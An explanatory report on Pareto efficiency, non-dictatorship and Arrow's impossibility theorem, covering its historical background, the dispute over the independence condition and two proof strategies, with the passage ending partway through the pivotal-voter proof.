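# Pareto efficiency and non-dictatorship as axioms for aggregating individual preferences

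## Preferences, profiles and majority cycles: the problem before 1950

Social choice theory is the study of rules that combine many people's preferences into one collective ranking or decision. Economists, philosophers and political scientists use it to study elections, committee votes and the distribution of income. This report covers two conditions on such rules. The Pareto condition, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, requires that if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts that option higher. Non-dictatorship requires that there be no one person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer. In work that began to appear in 1950, the American economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet both of these seemingly weak conditions together with a few other plausible requirements.

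Arrow's problem grew out of two older arguments, one among French mathematicians about elections and one among economists about whether anyone can compare one person's welfare with another's.

### A vocabulary for preferences

Suppose a town can afford one new building, and the alternatives are an art gallery (A), a bathhouse (B) and a clinic (C). Ruth, a resident, strictly prefers A to B if she likes the gallery better. She weakly prefers A to B if she likes the gallery better or is indifferent between the two. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), starts with weak preference, which he writes xRy, and uses it to define the other two relations. Strict preference, xPy, means that yRx is false, and indifference, xIy, means that xRy and yRx both hold.

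Arrow assumes that each person's preferences have two properties. Completeness means that for every pair x and y, xRy or yRx, or both. Ruth's preferences can be complete if she finds the gallery and the clinic equally good, but not if she has no idea how to compare them. Transitivity means that if xRy and yRz, then xRz. For example, if Ruth puts the gallery above the bathhouse and the bathhouse above the clinic, she also puts the gallery above the clinic. Preferences with both properties form a ranking from best to worst, possibly with ties. Three alternatives allow 13 such rankings, six of them without ties. "ABC" means the ranking with A first and C last.

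A profile lists each person's ranking. Ruth's ranking ABC, Omar's ACB and Lena's BCA form one of the 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles possible for three people. A social welfare function is a rule that turns each profile into one collective ranking, with ties allowed. For instance, the town could rank the buildings by their number of first places. A has two, B has one and C has none, so the collective ranking is ABC. A social choice function is a rule that turns each profile into one chosen alternative. For instance, the town could choose the building with the most first places, breaking ties alphabetically.

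The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow seeks a rule before anyone has collected the preferences. The rule must therefore give a result for all 2,197 profiles, including the difficult ones.

### The majority cycle

The obvious rule is to compare the buildings two at a time and let the majority decide each comparison. Suppose Ruth ranks them ABC, Omar ranks them BCA and Lena ranks them CAB.

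- A against B: Ruth and Lena prefer A, Omar prefers B. A wins 2–1.
- B against C: Ruth and Omar prefer B, Lena prefers C. B wins 2–1.
- C against A: Omar and Lena prefer C, Ruth prefers A. C wins 2–1.

The majority puts A above B, B above C and C above A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the discovery in 1785. Each resident has a coherent ranking, but the majority preference is complete without being transitive. No building is best, because whichever one the town picks, two of the three residents prefer the same alternative.

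In practice, the order of voting then decides the outcome. If the town votes first between A and B, and then between the winner and C, it gets the clinic. If it starts with B against C, it gets the gallery, and if it starts with C against A, it gets the bathhouse. Arrow thought that a pure case of the paradox had occurred in recent sessions of the US Congress, over federal aid to schools. The alternatives were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

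Three people ranking three alternatives without ties can form 216 profiles, of which only 12 produce a majority cycle. But a social welfare function must return a ranking for every profile, including these 12, so pairwise majority voting does not qualify. It does meet both of the conditions above, because a unanimous preference wins 3–0 and any two residents can outvote the third.

### What Borda and Condorcet disagreed about

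In 1770 the mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda complained to the French Academy of Sciences that the candidate with the most votes can be the one most voters like least. In his example, 8 of 21 electors vote for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, so A wins, although the other 13 all rank A last. In *On elections by ballot*, Borda compares B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a weaker third.

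His remedy, now called the Borda count, gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower and adds the points over all voters. Borda filled in the 21 ballots as one ABC, seven ACB, seven BCA and six CBA. A then scores 16, B 21 and C 26, which reverses the result of the ordinary vote. He justified giving each step down the ballot equal weight by arguing that when a voter places B between A and C, nobody has grounds for saying that B is closer to one than to the other. He also showed that a candidate's score equals the total number of votes the candidate would get in one-on-one contests against every rival.

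Condorcet agreed with Borda's complaint but rejected his remedy. He used the same one-on-one contests but, as the mathematician Barnett explains in *The French Connection*, he used the vote totals only to determine who won each contest. A candidate who beats every other in a pairwise majority vote is now called a Condorcet winner. In Borda's example that is C, who beats both rivals 13–8, so the two methods agree. Condorcet then constructed an election with 81 voters in which the methods disagree.

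| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | ABC |
| 1 | ACB |
| 29 | BAC |
| 10 | BCA |
| 10 | CAB |
| 1 | CBA |

A beats B by 41–40 and C by 60–21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B has the highest Borda score, with 109 points to 101 for A and 33 for C. Barnett points out that B scores higher than A on any scale that makes a first place worth more than a second, because B has 39 first places and 31 second places while A has 31 and 39.

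B comes out ahead under Borda's method because it beats C by 69–12, a bigger margin than A's over C. For Condorcet, that margin has no bearing on whether the voters prefer A or B, and in the direct contest they narrowly prefer A. If C withdrew, A would win under both methods. The disagreement is therefore about whether opinions of a third candidate may affect the collective ranking of the other two, a question that returns in Arrow's conditions and is still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists Steven Brams among those who would elect the Condorcet winner and Michael Dummett among those who side with Borda.

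Borda's method has the clear advantage of never producing a cycle, because it ranks candidates by their point totals. Condorcet knew that his own method could produce one. In his example with 60 voters, A beats B by 33–27, B beats C by 42–18 and C beats A by 35–25. He proposed accepting the majorities from the largest down until they yield a result. This gives B over C, then C over A, so B wins even though a majority prefers A to B. His general description of the procedure is so vague that later scholars have had to reconstruct what he meant.

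### Ordinal utility and the objection to comparing people

Borda's equal steps turn a ranking into quantities. Economists did something similar with utility, a number assigned to each alternative that is higher the more a person likes it. If utility is ordinal, only the order of the numbers matters, so Ruth's ranking ABC can be written as 3, 2, 1 or as 100, 2, 1. If it is cardinal, the sizes of the gaps matter too, and the second set of numbers means that Ruth likes the gallery far more than the other two alternatives. Even cardinal utility does not by itself allow comparisons between people. Like a temperature scale, it has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, so adding Ruth's utility to Omar's makes sense only after someone has fixed a common unit.

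Earlier economists had mostly thought of utility as an amount of pleasure. Irving Fisher in 1892 and Pareto in 1909 criticised that view, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their criticism made preference important to the social sciences. Economists continued to compare different people's utilities for longer, because a popular argument for redistribution depended on it. According to this argument, people value an extra pound less as their income rises, so a pound means less to the rich than to the poor. Moving a pound from rich to poor therefore raises total utility, as long as production does not suffer.

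Robbins, in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), objected to moving from claims about one person's preferences to comparisons between people. If a person values each further pound less, that describes only their own scale of preferences. It doesn't imply anything about how a rich person's pound compares with a poor person's. If two economists disagree about whether a man prefers n to m, they can ask him or watch what he chooses. If they disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than another man gets from £2,000, asking is useless, because each man may sincerely claim the greater satisfaction. A blood test would not settle the question either, because it would not measure satisfaction. And if a visitor from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste enjoy the same income ten times as much as their inferiors, Robbins thought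 we could call the view hateful but could not refute it.

Robbins granted that people compare satisfactions all the time, and that a society may find it convenient to treat everyone as equally capable of enjoying an income. He objected not to redistribution itself but to the claim that economics could establish this convention as fact, and so show that a graduated income tax does less harm than a flat poll tax. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a later reply to the economist Roy Harrod, he called the practical implications of their differences very slender. His argument establishes that such comparisons need an assumption that observing choices cannot supply, but not that all such assumptions are equally good. Some theorists brought comparisons back from the 1950s on, but the "new welfare economics" of the late 1930s set out to do without them.

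### What unanimity leaves open

One standard survived. Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice* gives the reason: to check for unanimity, nobody has to measure happiness or compare it across people. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible change would be a Pareto improvement on it. (The Pareto condition on collective rankings is a little weaker, since it applies only where everyone strictly prefers the same option.)

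Ruth and Omar have $100 to divide, and each cares only about their own share. If they take $40 each and leave $20 unclaimed, the outcome is inefficient, because either could take the remaining $20 without reducing the other's share. If they divide the full $100, one can gain only if the other loses, so every full division is efficient, including 50–50, 99–1 and 100–0. In whole dollars, there are 101 efficient divisions, and the Pareto criterion does not rank any of them above another.

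The Pareto criterion also does not always rank an efficient outcome above an inefficient one. Moving from the wasteful 40–40 to the efficient 100–0 is not a Pareto improvement, because Omar loses $40. Only 21 of the 101 full divisions, those from 40–60 to 60–40, improve on 40–40, and the criterion does not rank those 21 against one another. Pareto comparison therefore falls far short of the completeness of majority preference, although it is always transitive and majority preference is not.

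Arrow made the same point with a tax on a single commodity. Under the usual assumptions, abolishing the tax and suitably redistributing income can leave everyone better off. But many redistributions would do that, so society needs a further principle to choose among them. He also saw no reason to consider only changes that hurt nobody, unless one believes the status quo has some moral claim.

Nicholas Kaldor had tried to extend the criterion. Under his compensation principle, society should choose x over y if those who gain from x could compensate those who lose, leaving everyone better off than under y, even if no compensation is actually paid. Tibor Scitovsky found that the principle can recommend both x over y and y over x, so, like majority voting when it cycles, it can fail to rank the alternatives.

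### The Bergson–Samuelson welfare function

Bergson (1938), in *A reformulation of certain aspects of welfare economics*, put the missing value judgements into the theory openly. His welfare function assigns a number to each complete state of society, which covers details such as who consumes what and who does which work. The best state is the one with the highest number among those that resources and technology allow. Only the order of the numbers matters, so the function amounts to a collective ranking. Bergson also proposed that if everyone but one person is indifferent between two states, the collective ranking should follow that person's preference. Paul Samuelson developed the welfare function in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), and wrote in *Abram Bergson*, a memoir published by the National Academies Press, that much of his welfare economics "owes virtually everything" to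 the 1938 article. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) call the function a culmination of the new welfare economists' work.

Suppose Ruth gets x of the $100 and Omar gets y. The function W = √x + √y is highest when each gets $50, while W = 3√x + √y is highest when Ruth gets $90 and Omar gets $10. Both functions rise whenever either share rises, so both respect every Pareto improvement, and each gives a complete ranking of the divisions. They differ in how much weight they give to Ruth, and choosing that weight is an ethical judgement that somebody has to make.

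Bergson's function ranks social states for one given set of individual preferences. If tastes change, a new function may replace it, and the two need not be similar. The economist Ian Little later defended this freedom, writing that after a change of tastes we have "a new world and a new order". Arrow wanted a rule that covers every profile. He also called his rule a social welfare function, but described it as, in effect, a method of choosing which Bergson function to apply. *The death of welfare economics* (Igersheim, 2019) traces the long dispute over whether Arrow's theorem therefore damages Bergson's idea.

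A rule can respect unanimity and still be dictatorial. If a town always adopted Ruth's ranking, it would have a complete and transitive collective ranking for every profile, and it would never override a unanimous preference, because Ruth would share that preference. To exclude this rule, the town has to add non-dictatorship as a separate requirement. Pairwise majority voting meets both requirements but sometimes yields a cycle. By the late 1940s nobody had shown which rule, if any, should produce the collective ranking instead.

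## Arrow's conditions and theorem, 1950 to 1963

Arrow found an answer in the summer of 1948, while visiting the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked for the US Air Force. Researchers there were applying game theory to relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. This bothered the philosopher Olaf Helmer, because in the theory each player has a utility function, and a country is not a person. *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly, 1987) records Arrow's account of what followed. Arrow told Helmer that Bergson's welfare function dealt with the problem, and Helmer asked him to write up an explanation. Arrow then tried to build a collective ranking from individual rankings. He already knew that pairwise majority voting could cycle, so he tried other rules, and within a few weeks he had proved that no rule could meet a short list of conditions. He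 called the result an impossibility theorem. Tjalling Koopmans, his boss at the Cowles Commission, an economics research group in Chicago, thought this too pessimistic, so Arrow renamed it the "possibility theorem".

### The five conditions

Write xRᵢy, xPᵢy and xIᵢy for the weak preference, strict preference and indifference of person i. Without the subscript, R, P and I describe the collective ranking. The people and the alternatives stay fixed, and only the preferences vary from profile to profile. Modern versions of the theorem use five conditions:

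- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile of complete and transitive rankings.
- Collective ordering: the result is always complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if xPᵢy for every person i, then xPy.
- Independence: if each person ranks x and y the same way in one profile as in another, the collective ranking of x and y is the same for both profiles.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person d such that, for every profile and every pair x and y, xPy whenever d strictly prefers x to y.

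A social welfare function meets unrestricted domain and collective ordering by definition. Listing them separately makes it easier to see what happens without them.

Arrow at first defended collective ordering as part of what it means for a society to choose rationally. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this transfers a property of individual choice to groups. Arrow later argued, more practically, that a transitive ranking keeps the outcome from depending on the path a society takes to reach it. The town's choice of building did depend on the path, since the order of voting decided which building it got.

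The Pareto condition has two close variants. Strong Pareto requires xPy if everyone weakly prefers x to y and at least one person strictly prefers x. Pareto indifference requires xIy if everyone is indifferent between x and y. Suppose Ruth and Omar are dividing $100 again. Both strictly prefer 50–50 to 40–40, so weak Pareto ranks 50–50 higher. Ruth prefers 60–40 to 40–40, but Omar gets $40 either way and is indifferent. Strong Pareto ranks 60–40 higher, while weak Pareto allows any ranking of the two. If they take $40 each and neither cares whether someone burns or buries the other $20, Pareto indifference requires a tie between burning and burying.

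Any rule that meets strong Pareto also meets weak Pareto, so an impossibility theorem that assumes only weak Pareto excludes more rules. This is why weak Pareto is the usual choice. Bergson proposed that if everyone but one person is indifferent, society should follow that person's preference. Weak Pareto alone does not imply this. Arrow acknowledged in a footnote that his 1950 conditions implied something very similar, but not identical, to Bergson's proposal.

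### Good rules and efficient outcomes

The Pareto condition is a property of a rule. It applies to every profile and every pair of alternatives, including pairs that everyone ranks near the bottom. Pareto efficiency, which is easy to confuse with it, is a property of one outcome, given one profile and one set of feasible alternatives.

Ranking the buildings by their number of first places shows the difference. If nobody's ranking has ties, the building at the top is always efficient, because at least one resident likes it best and would lose from any change. But if all three residents rank the gallery first, the bathhouse second and the clinic third, the bathhouse and the clinic tie with no first places, although everyone prefers the bathhouse to the clinic. The rule therefore breaks weak Pareto even though it picks an efficient outcome. This matters if the gallery cannot be built, because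 the collective ranking then gives the town no reason to choose the bathhouse over the clinic. In *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) mentions this kind of case in a footnote and sets it aside as a small qualification.

In the other direction, if a rule meets weak Pareto and society always picks the highest-ranked feasible alternative, society will never pick an alternative when everyone strictly prefers another feasible one. It might still pick 40–40 over 60–40, since weak Pareto does not rank that pair. Strong Pareto rules this out and guarantees an efficient choice.

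### What Arrow assumed before 1963

Arrow's 1950 article and the 1951 first edition of his book use two other conditions in place of the Pareto condition. Positive association requires that if x is collectively above y, and x then rises or keeps its place in each person's ranking while nothing else changes, x stays collectively above y. Non-imposition requires that for every pair x and y, at least one profile of individual rankings ranks x strictly above y collectively.

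Together with independence, these conditions imply weak Pareto. Take any pair x and y.

1. By non-imposition, some profile produces xPy.
2. Move x to the top of every person's ranking in that profile and leave the order of the other alternatives alone. By positive association, xPy still holds, and now everyone strictly prefers x to y.
3. By independence, only the rankings of x and y matter to this result. So xPy holds in every profile in which everyone strictly prefers x to y.

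Positive association is necessary here. If the town always adopted the reverse of Ruth's ranking, its rule would meet non-imposition and independence but reject every unanimous preference. Robert Wilson showed in 1972 that dropping positive association allows few other rules. In the version of his result given in *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition* (Tanaka, 2003), a rule with an unrestricted domain that meets non-imposition and independence has either a dictator or an inverse dictator, whose strict preferences the rule always reverses, unless it is the null rule, which ties all the alternatives.

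The 1951 theorem also had a narrower domain condition, which required only that there be three alternatives that people could rank in any order. Arrow wanted to cover the economist's usual case, in which people care only about what they consume. The theorem does not apply to this case when there is a single commodity, because each person always prefers more of it, but it does apply when there are two. In Arrow's example, there are ten units of each commodity, and the first person gets 5 and 1, 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, with the rest going to the second person. Switching from one division to another gives each person more of one commodity but less of the other, so even entirely selfish people could rank the three divisions in any order.

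In 1957 the mathematician Julian Blau found that this was not enough. Suppose, for example, that the town must rank two possible roads, D and E, along with the three buildings. Either all three residents rank every building above both roads, or all of them rank both roads above every building. Otherwise their preferences can be anything. The town puts the kind of project that everyone prefers on top, copies Ruth's ranking of the buildings and ranks the roads by majority vote. This rule meets every condition on the 1951 list. The residents can rank the three buildings in any order, and Ruth is not a dictator, because the other two can outvote her on the roads.

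Arrow's argument yields a dictator over the three freely ranked alternatives. He had assumed that if a rule has no dictator over all the alternatives, it has none over any three of them. He told Kelly that this had seemed obvious. When Blau showed him the mistake, he said, he saw at once that requiring an unrestricted domain would correct it. Under that requirement, the town's rule would also have to work when residents disagree about whether roads or buildings come first.

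The correction made the theorem's assumptions stronger. In *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, Murakami (1961) agreed with Blau's criticism but worried that the revised theorem had lost much of its practical significance. He still argued that the essence of Arrow's argument survived. The example of the roads supports him, since the town avoids a dictator over everything only by accepting one over all its buildings.

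In the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, Arrow (1963) left the original text unchanged and added notes in which he restated the conditions. He assumed an unrestricted domain and replaced positive association and non-imposition with weak Pareto. The new version is more general because positive association, non-imposition and independence together imply weak Pareto, but a rule can satisfy weak Pareto without satisfying positive association.

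### The theorem

In the modern form of Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of people. Equivalently, any rule that meets unrestricted domain, collective ordering, weak Pareto and independence has a dictator. The theorem requires at least three alternatives because simple majority voting between two meets every condition when there are at least two voters.

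None of the five conditions is redundant. For the three residents and their three buildings, each of these rules breaks exactly one.

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Always rank the buildings ABC | Weak Pareto |
| Copy Ruth's ranking | Non-dictatorship |
| Borda count | Independence |
| Pairwise majority | Collective ordering |
| Pairwise majority, only for profiles in which at least two residents share a ranking without ties | Unrestricted domain |

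The fixed ranking ABC stays the same even if everyone prefers the clinic to the gallery. It satisfies independence because no change in preferences affects it, and it has no dictator because any resident may disagree with it.

In the last row, the majority ranking is the ranking that two residents share, so it cannot cycle. Nobody is a dictator, because each resident is sometimes outvoted by the other two. In 96 of the 216 profiles without ties, at least two residents share a ranking. Other restrictions also prevent cycles, including single-peaked preferences, where each person's liking falls off on either side of a favourite point on a common scale. Maskin describes ordinary majority voting as violating unrestricted domain rather than collective ordering, which treats it as undefined for profiles where the majority ranking cycles.

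Suppose an election uses the Borda count, and three voters rank the candidates ABC while two rank them BCA. The two then move C from second place to last, so their ranking becomes BAC.

| Candidate | Three ABC, two BCA | Three ABC, two BAC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3×2 + 2×0 = 6 | 3×2 + 2×1 = 8 |
| B | 3×1 + 2×2 = 7 | 3×1 + 2×2 = 7 |
| C | 3×0 + 2×1 = 2 | 3×0 + 2×0 = 0 |

B is ahead of A by 7 to 6 at first, but A is ahead by 8 to 7 after the change. No voter has changed their ranking of A and B, which three still rank one way and two the other. C was last in both counts, yet the collective ranking of A and B has reversed only because two voters ranked C lower, a reversal that independence rules out.

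### What it takes to be a dictator

Arrow began with a much stronger version of non-dictatorship, which barred anyone from dictating on even a single pair of alternatives. He told Kelly that he thought it would be easy to find a rule with different dictators on different pairs, and wanted an example to make his exposition clearer. He couldn't find one, because under the other conditions transitivity turns a dictator on one pair into a dictator on every pair. He could therefore weaken the condition to exclude only a person who dictates on every pair.

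Non-dictatorship excludes very little. Suppose that Ruth's preference prevails on every pair of alternatives unless all the other residents oppose her. She is not a dictator, but the town does not treat its residents equally. Equal treatment requires anonymity, which means that the collective ranking stays the same if people swap preferences, so that Ruth has Omar's ranking and Omar has Ruth's. A rule with a dictator cannot be anonymous. If Ruth's preferences always prevailed, then by anonymity Omar's would too, which is impossible when they disagree. Since Arrow's other conditions force a dictator, they also rule out equal treatment.

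A dictator must also prevail in every profile. If Ruth and Omar rank the buildings ABC and Lena ranks them CBA, the majority ranking is ABC and Ruth gets her way on every pair. She is still not a dictator, because Omar and Lena outvote her in other profiles. Aanund Hylland pointed out in 1986 that in a model with only one profile, anyone whose ranking matches the collective one counts as a dictator. He saw nothing necessarily wrong with that, since the process may be democratic and "one person simply turns out to be on the winning side".

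If the domain is restricted, a person's strict preferences can prevail in every profile without that person having any power. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theorem, Michael Morreau imagines a man called Zelig who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits closest to him. Zelig joins a committee of three that decides by pairwise majority. Whenever he strictly prefers x to y, so does his neighbour, and together they are a majority. Zelig's strict preferences therefore always prevail, so he meets the definition of a dictator even though he only follows someone else. An unrestricted domain prevents this because it includes profiles in which Zelig disagrees with both of the others. If he still prevailed in those profiles, it would be much more natural to call him a dictator.

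The definition of a dictator also allows other people's preferences, or considerations such as equality or rights, to decide between two alternatives when the dictator is indifferent between them.

### Why respect unanimity?

Arrow thought the Pareto condition hardly needed an argument. He wrote that one could dispute it only on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". His broad notion of preference helps his case. He distinguished a person's tastes, which concern their own consumption, from their values, which include their standards of fairness, and the rankings in his theory reflect values. So if everyone strictly prefers x to y, they have already considered whatever they believe about equality or the needs of others.

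The same breadth makes the condition more demanding. Arrow saw no formal difference between a man's dislike of factory smoke on his own land and his distaste for the existence of heathens in Central Africa. He argued that deciding which preferences count is itself a value judgement, though most people would want a society to ignore the second preference. Amartya Sen later used preferences about other people's private affairs to argue against the Pareto condition.

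### The dispute over independence

Most of the controversy has been about independence. According to Maskin, nearly every rule that people use or study meets unrestricted domain, Pareto and non-dictatorship, but very few meet independence. Arrow adopted independence because it seemed natural to him, and told Kelly that he might have been more disturbed if he had realised how crucial it was.

Independence allows a town to treat two proposals differently even when everyone's preferences about them are the same, though it may seem to forbid this. Suppose the town is considering a transfer from Peter, who is rich, to Paul, who is poor. Paul is for it and Peter is against. If Paul were rich and Peter poor, their preferences about the transfer would be the same, but it would take from the poor to give to the rich. The town can approve the first transfer and reject the second because they involve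 different pairs of alternatives. Independence only requires that the judgement on each pair stay the same as long as nobody's preference on that pair changes.

Arrow's best-known argument for independence concerns a candidate who dies after the voters have filled in their ballots. He thought the officials should strike out the dead candidate's name and consider only how the voters ranked the survivors. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. He gave an example in which rank-order voting fails this test. Two voters rank four candidates ABCD and a third ranks them CDAB, so in Borda points A has 7, C has 5, B has 4 and D has 2. If B dies and the officials count the shortened ballots, A and C tie with 4 points each, so A loses the lead even though every voter preferred A to B.

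Hansson (1973), in *The independence condition in the theory of social choice*, argued that Arrow had confused his independence condition with a different one. Independence concerns a change in preferences over a fixed list of candidates, whereas a candidate's death shortens the list and leaves the voters' preferences unchanged. Blin (1976) writes that the economist Charles Plott also noticed the mismatch, though Bordes and Tideman (1991) took a contrary view.

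Hansson's distinction matters. Suppose the officials calculate Borda scores once, from the full ballots, and then strike B from the finished ranking. A stays ahead of C, so B's death does not change the order of the survivors, but the procedure still violates independence in the five-voter example. Arrow's argument works if the result must also be the same when the candidate dies before the vote, because the ballots then contain no information about that candidate. But this adds an assumption about how a rule should treat different lists of candidates, and Arrow's framework has only one list.

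In 1963 Arrow gave another reason for independence, which was that one can ideally observe people's preferences among available alternatives, but not among alternatives that society cannot have. Hansson replied that this concerns only the alternatives available on a given occasion, whereas independence covers every subset of the alternatives. The political theorist Gerry Mackie (2003) objected that the argument conflates two meanings of "irrelevant". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with the US presidential election of 2000. Whether voters collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush should not depend on what they thought of Abraham Lincoln, who was not running. But independence also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, even though their preferences about him were as observable as any others.

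Arrow's case is more persuasive when the third alternative is actually unavailable. Suppose everyone accepts a division in which wine-lovers get more wine and less bread than abstainers, and then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow did not think the wine-lovers now deserved more than an equal share of the bread, because "desires in conflict with reality are not entitled to consideration". He presented this as his own value judgement.

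Maskin defends independence differently, arguing that it prevents spoilers. In an example based on the Republican primaries of 2016, 40% of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump, and 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio. Trump has the most first-place votes, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to the bottom of their ballots, Kasich would have 60% of the first-place votes and win. Nobody would have changed their ranking of Kasich and Trump, so a rule that meets independence must rank those two the same way in both cases.

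Maskin nevertheless thinks the condition too strong. If a voter ranks C between B and A, that is some evidence that the voter sees a large gap between B and A, and there is less reason to think so if C comes below both. This inference holds on average if an observer has no advance information that distinguishes the alternatives, but it may be wrong about any particular voter. Maskin therefore proposes to apply independence only when each voter also keeps the same number of alternatives between the two being compared. His weaker condition still prevents Rubio from spoiling the election, because Rubio's supporters never rank him between Kasich and Trump. It permits the reversal in the five-voter example, where two voters move C from between B and A to the bottom.

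Fairness also counts against independence. Mark Fleurbaey (2007) gives an example in which Ann has ten apples and two oranges and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. The allocation is envy-free if neither would rather have the other's basket. To check this, we need to know how Ann and Bob compare the allocation with a third alternative in which they swap baskets. A rule that ranks an allocation higher for being envy-free must therefore use information that independence excludes.

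In defence of independence, the political scientist Iain McLean argues that voting methods without it are grossly open to manipulation. In the five-voter example, suppose the two voters' true ranking is BAC. A wins by 8 to 7 if they vote honestly, but their favourite, B, wins by 7 to 6 if they pretend to prefer C to A. Arrow had deliberately left strategic voting out of his thesis, so this was not one of his own reasons for the condition.

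In 1986 Kelly asked Arrow which open problem in social choice theory he would most like to see solved, and Arrow chose the search for a weaker independence condition. He had come to think it reasonable to compare two alternatives by way of a third, but he did not want the comparison to depend on everyone's entire ranking. He hoped the right condition would make a satisfactory rule possible.

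## How the theorem is proved, from 1951 to today

The proofs of Arrow's theorem show why independence is crucial. If a group prevails against everyone else on one pair of alternatives in one profile, independence guarantees that it will prevail on that pair whenever opinion divides the same way. The other conditions extend the group's power to every other pair.

Most published proofs follow one of two strategies, as D'Antoni (2024) points out in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*. Some shrink a powerful group until only a dictator is left, as Arrow did in 1963. Others look for a voter whose change of mind tips the collective ranking, and show that this voter is a dictator.

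### A proof by decisive groups

The proof shows that, with at least three alternatives and a finite number of people, any rule that meets unrestricted domain, collective ordering, weak Pareto and independence has a dictator.

A group controls the pair (x, y) if xPy holds whenever all its members strictly prefer x to y, whatever anyone else prefers. Controlling (x, y) is different from controlling (y, x). A group is decisive if it controls every pair, and a dictator is a decisive group of one.

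The proof also needs a weaker notion. A group prevails on (x, y) if xPy holds whenever all its members strictly prefer x to y and everyone else strictly prefers y to x. Independence implies that the group prevails if xPy holds in even one profile with this division of opinion, because each person ranks x and y the same way in all such profiles.

The Borda count shows that, without independence, a group that gets its way in one profile may not get it in another. In the earlier election with five voters, the two who preferred B to A got their way when they ranked C second, but not when they ranked it last.

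**Everyone together.** By weak Pareto, the whole society is a decisive group.

**From one pair to all pairs.** Suppose a group G prevails on (x, y), and let a and b be two other alternatives. Unrestricted domain allows this profile:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G | a, x, y, b |
| Everyone else | y first, x last, a and b between them in any order |

1. Everyone prefers a to x, so aPx by weak Pareto.
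2. G prevails on (x, y), so xPy.
3. Everyone prefers y to b, so yPb by weak Pareto.
4. By transitivity, aPb.

Here all members of G prefer a to b, while the others may rank a and b in any way, including as a tie. By independence, the collective ranking of a and b does not depend on the positions of x and y. Therefore aPb holds in every profile where all members of G prefer a to b, so G controls (a, b).

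The argument also works with three alternatives. If a is the same alternative as x, leave out line 1, and if b is the same as y, leave out line 3. So if G prevails on a pair, it controls any pair that results from replacing one of the two alternatives with a third. Repeated replacements lead through all six ordered pairs of x, y and z:

(x, y) → (x, z) → (y, z) → (y, x) → (z, x) → (z, y) → (x, y)

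With more alternatives, the same replacements reach all the other pairs. A group that prevails on one pair is therefore decisive.

**Splitting a group.** Suppose G is decisive and has at least two members. Divide it into two parts, G₁ and G₂, with at least one person in each. Unrestricted domain allows this profile:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G₁ | xyz |
| G₂ | yzx |
| Everyone else | zxy |

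All of G prefers y to z, so yPz. Because the collective ranking is complete, either xPz or zRx.

- If xPz, then G₁ has prevailed on (x, z), since nobody else prefers x to z. So G₁ is decisive.
- If zRx, then yPz and transitivity give yPx. (If xRy held instead, zRx and xRy would imply zRy, which contradicts yPz.) Only G₂ prefers y to x, so G₂ has prevailed on (y, x) and is decisive.

Either way, a smaller group is decisive. The proof starts with the whole society and repeatedly splits whichever part is decisive. Since the number of people is finite, this ends with a single decisive person, the dictator. If each split is as equal as possible, a society of a million people needs at most 20 splits.

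The profile in the splitting argument is the Condorcet cycle. Let Ruth be G₁, Omar G₂ and Lena everyone else, with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB respectively. Under majority voting, Ruth and Omar are a decisive group, and they put B above C. The majority also puts C above A. Transitivity would then require B above A, so Omar would prevail over both of the others. But the majority puts A above B, so majority voting avoids making Omar a dictator only by violating transitivity.

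### The voter who tips the result

Salvador Barberà introduced the second strategy in 1980. In *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Geanakoplos (2005) explains that Barberà's pivotal voter was easier to find than Arrow's decisive voter, but harder to prove a dictator. Geanakoplos simplified both parts by looking for a voter who can move an alternative from the bottom of the collective ranking to the top.

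His proof starts with the lemma that if every voter ranks B either first or last, society must also rank B first or last, even if the voters are evenly split. Suppose instead that society ranks some A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as some C. Now let every voter who does not already prefer C to A move C above A. Since B is at one end of each ranking, they can do this without changing their preferences between A and B or between B and C. By independence and transitivity, society still ranks A at least as high as C. But everyone now prefers C to A, so by weak Pareto society must rank C above A, which is a contradiction.

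Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena all rank B last. Weak Pareto then requires society to rank B last too. Ruth moves B from last place to first in her ranking, then Omar does the same, then Lena. Once all three rank B first, society must too. At some point in this sequence B leaves the bottom of society's ranking, and by the lemma it goes straight to the top. Say this happens when Omar moves it.

To see that Omar controls (A, C), let him rank the buildings ABC. Ruth keeps B first and Lena keeps it last, but they may rank A and C however they like.

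- Everyone ranks A and B as they did just before Omar moved B, when B was at the bottom. So society puts A above B.
- Everyone ranks B and C as they did just after he moved it, when B was at the top. So society puts B above C.

Society puts A above C by transitivity, and independence implies that it does so whenever Omar does. The same argument with A and C exchanged shows that he also controls (C, A).

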